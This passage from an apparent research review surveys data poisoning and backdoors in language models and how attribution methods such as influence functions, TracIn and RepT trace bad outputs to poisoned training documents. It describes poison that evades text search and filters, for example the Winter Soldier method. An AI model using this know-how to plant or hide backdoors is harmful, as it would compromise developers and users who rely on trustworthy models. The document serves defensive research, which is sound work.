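Larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning. They pretrained five models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned text praising one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19.0 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

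The poison in that study had no trigger, so the planted preference was not a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning may weaken a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. The two studies also used models of different sizes and trained them differently after the poisoning, so comparing them doesn't show what makes poison last.

Evidence from other backdoors mostly suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. The triggers in *Gaperon* worked more often in its largest model than in its smallest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poison examples than one with 1.5 billion.

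These experiments don't establish how many documents it would take to poison one of today's strongest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result concerns a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, and that the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones. A backdoor that makes an agent search for private data and send it to an attacker is more complex and could take more documents to plant.

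### Output that never appears in the training text

The poison documents Souly and colleagues used contain both the trigger and the gibberish that follows it, so an investigator who knew the trigger could find them with a text search. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that poison can work even when it contains neither the full trigger nor the full response.

Researchers wanted to give the owner of a dataset a way to prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and kept this sequence out of the training data. The poison was other text that would change the weights in nearly the same way as the secret sequence. Each piece of training text moves the weights in a direction given by its gradient, so if two texts have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, training on one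 can teach the model something about the other.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions.

This design lets researchers calculate exactly how often a clean model would pass by luck. If the model's vocabulary has V tokens and the test accepts its top ℓ predictions, a randomly chosen token has an ℓ/V chance of being among them. Here V was 49,136, so the chance for the top 20 was about 1 in 2,457. The chance that all n such tokens are included is (ℓ/V)ⁿ, and a binomial test covers cases where only some are. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did so well on four secrets of five tokens each that a clean model would have had about a 10⁻⁵⁵ chance of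 matching it.

That is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secrets. It does not measure how often the model would give the secret response, because a token can be among the top 20 predictions and still be unlikely. Bouaziz and colleagues do show examples in which a model gives the secret response to the secret prompt and not to other prompts.

If the attacker in the running example had used this method, the gardening pages would contain neither "copper teapot Thursday" nor a recipe for leek soup. A search for the phrase would find nothing, and a search for the recipe would find only unrelated cookery sites. An empty search result therefore doesn't prove that the training data was clean, and a page that matches the bad output may have had no part in the attack. The sample of poison printed in *Winter Soldier* includes a few fragments of the secret sequence,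 but fragments that short would also match many harmless documents. In principle, methods that compare gradients are more likely to find the poison, because they look for the property that made it work.

This attack requires the attacker to know the developer's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and to have a trained model of their own to prepare the poison. The poison also looks nothing like normal writing, and a standard quality classifier run by Bouaziz and colleagues rated every sample as low quality. They did not test whether the secrets would survive later training.

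The poison in *Phantom Transfer* gives an attacker the same advantage but reads like ordinary short answers, with all explicit references to the favoured subject removed. However, it works in fine-tuning and needs far more examples. Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which mentioning one subject made the model favour another, even though they had filtered references to both out of the poison. Half of the 50,000 training examples for that version were poison.

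### What filters remove

The researchers in these experiments can establish cause and effect because they know which documents are poison and can train comparable models without them. But they also guarantee that the poison reaches the model. Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, and Souly and colleagues counted the documents the model trained on. A real attacker would have to publish more than 250 pages to get 250 past a developer's crawler, filters and deduplication.

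How many more depends mainly on the kind of page. In the test by Graf and colleagues, the filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and only 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so most of the losses were not caused by the poison. Deduplication did not affect how many planted comments survived.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the deliberately faulty output of Poison Fountain. FineWeb's filters removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, largely because it looked like technical documentation, and they also removed 99.7% of real technical documentation. Filters for code only reduced the share of faulty files from 66.5% to 65.2%. Deduplication would have removed only 16 of the 525 pages that Common Crawl captured from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze, because both generate new text for almost every page.

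Rewriting is more effective against some kinds of poison. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on several kinds of poison, using 257 to 310 documents for each. In poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, the trigger and the gibberish response both survived in only 1.2% of documents. At that rate, an attacker would need about 21,000 documents for 250 to survive with both. In poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

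So rewriting may break many backdoors but still let ordinary propaganda through. It offers no protection if the developer also trains on the original pages. It could also leave an investigator with a harmful passage that has lost its trigger and no longer matches the wording of the source page.

Filters for catching poison have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poison examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most versions found no poison. The best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.378 out of 1. In *Phantom Transfer*, neither word-frequency filters nor language-model judges flagged more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the poison's effect but did not reliably stop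 it.

The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026), designed for datasets of images and captions, did much better. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. A developer cleaning a dataset before training can often accept losing one clean example in twenty. But in a traceback through a web-scale corpus, where poison is so rare, the same error rate would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

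## Theory: how attribution scores a training document

A text search can miss poison documents, so a developer may have to rely on attribution scores. Most of these scores approximate the result of an experiment that would take too much compute to run.

### Retraining without a document

In the ideal experiment, the developer trains the model again without the document, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models on a number called the target function. A common choice is the loss on the bad output, which is low when the model gives that output a high probability. If training on a gardening page caused the model to answer with a leek soup recipe, removing the page should raise the loss on that recipe.

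Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the exact effect of removing a group of documents S as

f(θ without S) − f(θ),

where θ stands for the trained weights and f for the target function. The group can be a single document.

Testing 10,000 documents one at a time would take 10,000 training runs. According to *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, dividing credit exactly would require a run for every possible subset of the documents, or over a billion runs for 30 documents.

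### From reweighting to a score

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, avoid retraining by considering the effect of making a document count slightly more or less in training, instead of removing it.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over N documents, R(θ). Suppose one document z counts for a little extra, ε. The best weights are then those that minimise

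R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ),

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on that document. Each document normally counts for 1/N, so setting ε to −1/N removes z altogether.

At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇R + ε∇ℓ = 0. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + g_train = 0, or dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · g_train. Removing the document therefore shifts the weights by about (1/N) H⁻¹ · g_train. Multiplying that shift by the slope of the loss on the bad output, g_test, gives the estimated change in that loss. The factor 1/N is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking, so the score is usually written without it:

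score = g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training document. It has one entry for each model weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. g_test is the same gradient for the bad output. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss. One document can move the weights much further where the curvature is low than where it is high, because the rest of the corpus constrains them less there. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for this.

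With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the bad output, so the document made that output more likely. Some papers, such as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), instead calculate the effect of adding weight to a document, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. An investigator who confused the two conventions would read the ranking in reverse.

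### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The curvature is 4 along the first and 1 along the second, so H = diag(4, 1) and H⁻¹ = diag(1/4, 1). The bad output has the gradient g_test = (2, 1). A poison page has the gradient (1, 1), and a benign page about soup has the gradient (2, 0).

| Page | Influence score | Plain dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, (1, 1) | 2 × ¼ × 1 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
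| Benign, (2, 0) | 2 × ¼ × 2 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 1.0 | 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 |

The influence score ranks the poisoned page above the benign one, and the plain dot product reverses that order. The first weight could stand for general knowledge of cooking, which thousands of pages have already determined, and the second for the odd link between "copper teapot Thursday" and soup. The benign page matches the bad output more strongly overall, but only because of the first weight, which a single page changes little.

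If the corpus has 10,000 documents, removing the poison page would raise the loss by an estimated 1.5/10,000, or 0.00015. Nobody would notice a change that small in the model's behaviour, so the score is useful for ranking documents but doesn't show that any one of them is responsible.

### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. It may also have no usable inverse. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a neural network's H can be singular, meaning the loss has no curvature in some directions, or indefinite, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions.

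Practical methods therefore use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which can be built from first derivatives. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) writes it as GᵀG + λI, where G holds the gradients of all the training documents, one per row. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so the matrix always has an inverse.

This substitution changes what the score estimates. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that damped scores approximate the result of adjusting the finished model to reduce a document's importance, with a penalty for moving the weights or changing the outputs on the training data. This gives a locally adjusted version of the released model, which can differ from a model trained from scratch without the document.

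### What each method needs

Attribution methods differ in how they calculate a score and in what the developer must have kept. All of them need the training documents or something computed from them.

| Family | How it scores a document | What the developer must also have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse curvature (influence functions) | The influence formula | Final weights |
| Checkpoints (TracIn) | Dot products of gradients, added up over training | Checkpoints and learning rates |
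| Random projection (TRAK, LoGRA) | The influence formula on shortened gradients | Final weights, and an index of shortened gradients to avoid recomputing them |
| Representation similarity (RepSim) | Similarity between the model's internal activations | Final weights, or stored activations |
| Unrolling (SGD-influence, MAGIC) | The document's effect, followed through every later update | Starting weights, data order and optimizer settings |
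| Datamodels | A prediction of the output from the list of documents used | Many models retrained on different subsets |

TracIn estimates how much each training step on a document lowered the loss on the bad output, then adds up these reductions over the run. Each step moves the weights by −η · g_train, where η is the learning rate, or step size. This lowers the loss by about η × (g_test · g_train). Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain that the original version counts a document only at the steps that used it, whereas a simpler version, TracInCP, scores every document at every saved checkpoint. TracInCP therefore doesn't need a record of which documents were in which batch. Both versions use the plain dot product, so at a single checkpoint they could make the ranking error in the two-weight example.

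Random projection makes the influence formula practical to compute by compressing each gradient into a much shorter vector, but it loses some accuracy. Representation similarity takes even less computation because it needs no gradients. It compares the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) that the prompt and the document produce. The documents it finds are those the model represents similarly to the prompt, which may not be the ones that caused the behaviour. For example, a tax guide could resemble the tax question more closely than any page about roses does.

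Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a weakness that all gradient-based methods share. Once a model predicts a document confidently, its loss and gradient on that document are small, so the document gets a low score even if it had a large effect earlier in training. This is a particular problem with backdoors because models tend to memorise poison documents. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale the scores to remove the penalty for low loss. Using earlier checkpoints might also help, if the developer kept some from before the model learned the backdoor.

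### Networks without a single best solution

The derivation above assumes that the loss is convex, so that there is one best set of weights, and that training finds it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Its loss surface has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them exactly.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer a justification that doesn't require convexity. They start from unrolling, which follows a document's effect through the training run. Let r be the accumulated effect on the weights. Each update preserves part of the existing effect, depending on the curvature, and adds a new contribution whenever the document is in the batch. In a simplified version with one weight, constant curvature h and constant gradient g, the rule is

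r_next = (1 − ηh) · r + ηg.

After enough steps, r stops changing. Setting r_next equal to r gives r = g/h, the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version for long training runs, under certain assumptions. Their result helps explain why influence functions can work in deep learning, but a particular language model may not have trained for long enough, or met the assumptions, for it to apply.

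Convexity doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) tested logistic regression, a convex model, on image, text and audio data. Influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing examples, especially when the model had about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

### Errors along the training run

Unrolling follows the training process, so it should be more accurate than a formula applied only to the final weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where it goes wrong. To find an example's true effect, they left it out of a single update, replayed the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in loss. They then compared the true effects with the estimates using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order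 and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The largest correctable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2, a small language model, it raised the correlation from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.480 to 0.842 at the lowest. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the correlation rose from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest rate and from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest.

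Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each update responds linearly to a small change. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the training steps after the document, so a poison page from early in a long pretraining run would be harder to score accurately than one from the end. The experiments covered a short stretch of continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so they don't show how large the error gets over trillions of tokens.

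In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got much better results by calculating the derivative through the whole training run exactly. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. On the Gemma test, existing methods did no better than random guessing.

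However, MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change to a document's importance changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, though developers can often modify them before training. An investigator must work with the run that produced the released model, and that run may not have been smooth. The correlations from the two studies are also not directly comparable, because one study removed a random 1% of the data and the other removed one document from one update.

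### Variation between runs

Training a model twice on the same documents produces different weights, because both the starting weights and the order of the data are usually random. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The second part has nothing to do with the choice of documents.

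The effect of randomness in training varies widely. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models several times on each of many subsets of the training data. Randomness in training caused 3.43 times as much variance as changing the subset for a typical test image, but only 0.39 times as much for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared repeated runs of the Pythia language models and found that the larger ones differed less from run to run.

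A developer choosing data for its next model may want an average over many training runs, but someone tracing a backdoor needs to know why one particular released model gave a soup recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that only the choice of documents can change the result. A developer can do the same only if it saved the random seeds and the data order, and ideally the exact software configuration.

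A score based on average predictions can also miss important documents. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They propose scoring a document by how much it changes the whole distribution of outputs. Such a score could detect poison that makes a backdoor's planted behaviour appear in some training runs but not others.

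### Documents that act together

The straight-line approximation makes influence scores additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. The actual effects of redundant documents, such as the 100 gardening pages, don't add up this way.

The two-weight example shows how this leads to an underestimate. Suppose the poison pages are almost the only ones that involve the link between the phrase and soup, and they supply 0.8 of the total curvature of 1 in that direction. The influence formula uses the full curvature to estimate the effect of removing all 100 pages, although removing them would leave a curvature of only 0.2. A Newton step, a more accurate approximation that recalculates the curvature after the removal, would give a shift five times as large.

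Rubinstein and Hopkins recalculate the curvature for each example separately and add up the results. This greatly improved accuracy in their tests, but it would do little here because each poison page supplies only 0.008 of the curvature, so removing one changes its own estimate by less than 1%. Their guarantee also assumes that different examples affect the model in mostly unrelated directions, which is not true of 100 near-copies.

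Influence functions can underestimate the effects of groups of training examples and still rank those groups accurately. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They chose groups whose effects would be hard for influence functions to predict, such as clusters of similar examples. The predicted effects were mostly too small, but their rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. All the models were logistic regressions, and Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples to show that the pattern need not hold in general.

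Heo and colleagues found less reassuring results with groups of very similar examples. They tested six combinations of dataset and model, including neural networks, and the correlation for ordinary influence functions ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding a term for each pair of examples in the group raised the correlation by up to 0.67. Each term is large when both examples would shift the model in similar ways. A group of 100 pages has 10,000 such terms, counting each page with itself and each pair in both orders, so the correction can be large even when every individual score is small.

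Choi and colleagues point out that a group's total score near zero may mean that none of its documents matter, or that some strongly encourage the output while others strongly discourage it. An investigator who adds up scores by website could therefore overlook a site with both poison and useful pages.

The main danger for a traceback is error that affects some pages more than others. If the scores of redundant poison pages are five times too small while those of unrelated benign pages are about right, the poison pages could rank below the benign ones.

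### Different questions, different rankings

Attribution methods often rank the same documents differently, and researchers have usually blamed approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a more basic cause is that the methods estimate the answers to different counterfactual questions. They define such a question by three choices:

- the behaviour, which is the number used to measure the output, such as the loss or the model's raw score for an answer
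- the intervention, which is the change to the training data, such as removing a document or giving it extra weight
- the training process that follows the change, such as one further update or complete retraining.

Influence functions estimate how the loss would change if a document's weight increased slightly and the model then settled into a nearby optimum. Leave-one-out retraining trains the model again from scratch without the document. TracIn adds up the effects of single updates at different points in training. These methods could rank documents differently even if each were calculated perfectly.

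To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. This model has one best solution, so they could very accurately calculate the effects of removing or reweighting an example. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images, changing one of the three choices at a time, then repeated the comparison on a small neural network. The table shows the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

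| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the next-best answer | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score for the answer | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One update and five updates | 0.957 | 0.970 |
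| Training process | One update and inverse curvature | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The logistic regression results support the argument well. The rankings from one update and from inverse curvature were almost unrelated, even though both describe the effect of the same training images on the same loss. Approximation error matters too, since the inverse-curvature estimate became less accurate as the extra weight increased, even when the researchers kept all three choices fixed. The neural network's near-zero agreement between removal and extra weight is harder to interpret, because the network has no single best solution and the researchers re-optimized it only locally.

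Disagreement between two methods is therefore not evidence that either has failed. An investigator first has to decide which question to ask. For a traceback, Shan and colleagues' definition of responsibility largely settles this: the behaviour is the specific failure, the intervention is removing a whole group, and the training process is retraining. Ordinary influence functions match none of these exactly.

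The measured behaviour is the easiest choice to change. The loss on a complete reply is an average over all its tokens, so a planted wrong answer at the end of a long, otherwise normal explanation may hardly affect it. In a backdoor test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, measuring only the answer instead of the whole reply nearly doubled TracIn's detection score.

### Comparing scores with retrained models

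The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well its scores predict the outputs of retrained models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives a typical procedure. The researchers draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data, and train a new model on every one. For a given prompt, they record each model's output, measured for example by its loss. They also predict the output by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

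LDS = Spearman(sum of scores in each subset, output of the model trained on that subset).

If a method predicts the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for four subsets and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Only the order counts, so a method can get a perfect LDS even if it underestimates every effect by the same factor. Researchers usually average the correlation over many prompts.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) estimates that this kind of evaluation usually requires retraining the model hundreds or even thousands of times. Researchers therefore run it on small models or small datasets, and a good result there doesn't guarantee accuracy on a large language model. For models that are too large to retrain many times, *Bergson* includes a substitute test that takes less compute. It uses a set of invented facts to check whether a method retrieves the documents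 that logically support an output.

Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS. If λ is the ratio of the variance from randomness in training to the variance from changing the subset, and researchers average R runs per subset, the measured correlation is about the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). At λ = 3.43, the typical ratio Vary and colleagues measured for images, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. At the GPT-2 ratio of 0.39, it would score about 0.85 and 0.96. An LDS of 0.5 could therefore result from a mediocre method or a noisy test. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it, which let them reproduce the standard five-run score with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

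Even a noise-free LDS could be nearly uninformative about backdoors. A random half of the corpus in the running example would contain about 50 of the 100 poison pages, and almost always between 35 and 65. The chance that it would contain none is less than one in 10³⁰. If 35 pages were enough to plant the backdoor, nearly all the retrained models would have it, and if 65 were too few, hardly any would. In either case, the test would show almost nothing about which documents cause the backdoor.

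A more direct test is to remove all the flagged documents, retrain once and try the trigger. If the backdoor disappears, the flagged group contained enough of the poisoned documents that the backdoor did not form without them, though it may also contain harmless pages. A second run that removes the same number of randomly chosen documents would help rule out chance variation. This takes only two training runs, but for a large model even one may cost too much.

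## Tests with planted poison: whether attribution finds it

Researchers have tested attribution on planted poison in image classifiers and malware detectors, and later in language models. Some also removed the examples a method picked out and retrained the model to see whether the bad behaviour disappeared.

### Clustering and unlearning

Shan and colleagues, who defined the traceback problem, also built the first tool for it. The tool doesn't score training examples one by one. It repeatedly splits the training set into two groups and clears the group that did not contribute to the failure, until only poison is left. Each round has three steps:

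1. For every example not yet cleared, the tool estimates how the weights in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to forget it. Forgetting an example means giving every possible label the same probability.
2. A clustering program sorts the examples into two groups, so that examples needing similar changes end up together.
3. The tool makes the model forget one of the groups. It fine-tunes the model to give every label the same probability on that group and the usual labels on the rest of the training data. Then it tries the input that caused the failure again. If the loss on the wrong answer has not risen, the model is just as confident in its mistake without the group, so the tool clears the group.

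The third step gives a clear signal. In one attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. Unlearning a clean group lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning a group containing poison raised it to 6.91.

Shan and colleagues tried nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. The first four attacks in the table add a trigger to some pictures and give them a false label. These poisoned pictures made up 10% of the data. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew keep the correct labels and alter the pictures too slightly for people to notice, to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The last attack makes a malware detector pass malicious files as safe.

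| Attack | Dataset | Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (coloured square) | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet (coloured square) | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor (eyeglasses) | Wenger Face | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
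| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% |

An ordinary influence function did much worse. On the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, its precision and recall were both under 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, whereas the clustering tool took under two and a half hours on one. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples working as a group.

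The poison that the tool missed was mostly ineffective. In the eyeglasses attack, removing the missed pictures lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poison pictures lowered it by 1.02%. Missing these pictures hardly matters to a developer who wants to repair a model, but a developer trying to identify everyone involved would overlook any contributor whose poison did not work.

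Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own tool. In the strongest attempt with the Trojan attack, they added 10,000 pictures designed to fill the gap between the poison and the clean data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21.0% of the time.

These results are hard to apply to language models. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, so forgetting an example is easy to define. The tool also fine-tunes the model on the whole training set in every round. That is feasible with 2.6 million photographs of faces, but with trillions of tokens it could take a large part of the compute used for the original training run.

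### Influence scores on poisoned images

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried to make influence scores themselves more accurate by correcting for the low scores that confidently learned examples receive. In one test, they trained a classifier on 10,000 photographs to separate frogs from aeroplanes, with 150 handwritten zeros added to the aeroplane class. They asked which training pictures had led the model to its answer on a new zero. The existing methods consistently failed to rank the 150 zeros highly, and the correction raised their AUPRC by up to 25 times. On real attacks on image, speech and text models, the best corrected method often found all the poison without flagging any clean data.

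Hammoudeh and Lowd used the same scores to look for the inputs an attacker had targeted. A small amount of poison can change a prediction only if each poison example has a large effect, so a targeted input has an unusual number of highly influential training examples. A developer with many strange outputs could use this pattern to decide which to investigate as possible attacks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, score every training picture against a misclassified picture. They then blur, rotate or recolour the misclassified picture, give it a random label and score the training pictures again. Scores for poisoned training pictures drop consistently, while scores for clean ones follow no clear pattern. The method flags a training picture if its score drops sharply under nearly all the alterations.

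They poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, using three attacks on each. Precision ranged from 2.1% to 37.3%, so most of the flagged pictures were not poisoned. But when they retrained without the flagged pictures, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six tests. EK-FAC, a widely used way of calculating influence functions, achieved this in only three. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the new method found 19.4% of the poison. Removing that part stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% instead had no effect.

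So a method can be accurate enough to repair a model and still be far too inaccurate to support an accusation.

The share of poison probably accounts for some of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Both groups tried the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues measured a precision of under 69% for an ordinary influence function with 10% poison, while EK-FAC had a precision of 2.8% with 1% poison. The tests also used different networks and different versions of the influence function.

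Starting from several bad outputs helps attribution. In a test with 10% poison on Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, the precision of Δ-Influence rose from 49.0% with one misclassified picture to 66.7% with five. Using ten brought little further improvement.

### Language models with planted triggers

Language models have many more weights than these classifiers, so most tests fine-tune only an adapter and look for poison only in the fine-tuning data. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares three gradient-based influence methods with representation similarity on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Each method was used to find training examples with the same trigger as a test prompt. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was correct.

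| Number of triggers in the data | Influence methods, Llama 2 | Influence methods, Mistral | Representation similarity, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–73% | 79–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 33–52% | 31–39% | 100% |
| 5 | 26–43% | 16–20% | 96–100% |

When there is one trigger, a method only has to separate triggered examples from the rest, but with three or five it also has to tell the triggers apart, which the influence methods did badly.

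In another test in the same paper, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples, with no trigger, into 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. The simplest influence method did much worse when the harmful share was smaller. On Llama 2, it ranked a harmful example first in 95.0% of cases when half the data was harmful, but in 0.1% when the share was 8%. On Mistral, the figure fell from 82.5% to 21.2%.

Representation similarity still ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time, but at the 8% share, its top 20 results included only about half of the 20 harmful examples on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral. A developer who checked only the first result would therefore overestimate how well the method works.

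*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a later paper from much the same research group, introduces RepT (Representation Gradient Tracing). RepT gives each example a signature with two parts. The first is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The second is a gradient at the first token of the reply, taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights. It shows how the activations would have to change for the model to begin that reply. RepT normally uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it. It ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output.

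Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B by poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts. The established gradient-based methods had an AUPRC of 0.04 to 0.11 across the three models, mostly close to chance, while RepT scored 1.00 on all three models.

The gradient-based methods had some success when the planted examples were harmful answers without a trigger. LESS, which compares compressed gradients, scored between 0.59 and 0.73 in that test.

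RepT's perfect score is partly due to an easy test. The clean examples came from a general collection of instructions and answers, which almost certainly never contained the trigger, so any method that recognised the trigger would have found the poison. RepT also requires a marked boundary between prompt and reply. Fine-tuning examples have one, but web pages don't, so an investigator would have to choose where to put it in scraped text.

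### Innocent documents with the same trigger

A real trigger may also appear in innocent documents, such as a forum post that quotes it. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues tested whether attribution can distinguish such documents from poison.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations and answers. Every prompt began with a label that placed it in either a "review set" or a "practice set", and some ended with a note about a "calibration protocol". The backdoor needed both the review label and the note:

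- 500 poison examples had the review label, the note and a wrong answer.
- 500 innocent examples had the practice label, the note and the correct answer.
- 4,000 clean examples had either label, no note and the correct answer.

The finished model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the review label and the note. It answered about 94% of ordinary review questions correctly and did equally well on practice questions with the note.

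Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.492, averaged over three training runs that varied widely, against 0.105 for a random ranking. About 106 of the 500 innocent examples with the note were among its top 500 results, roughly twice as many as chance would put there. The gradient-based methods depended heavily on which part of the reply the researchers measured:

| Method | AUPRC, whole reply | AUPRC, answer token only |
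|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 |

When aimed at the answer token, TracIn ranked almost none of the innocent examples that contained the note in its top 500. It beat representation similarity, which had easily beaten the influence methods in the 2024 test.

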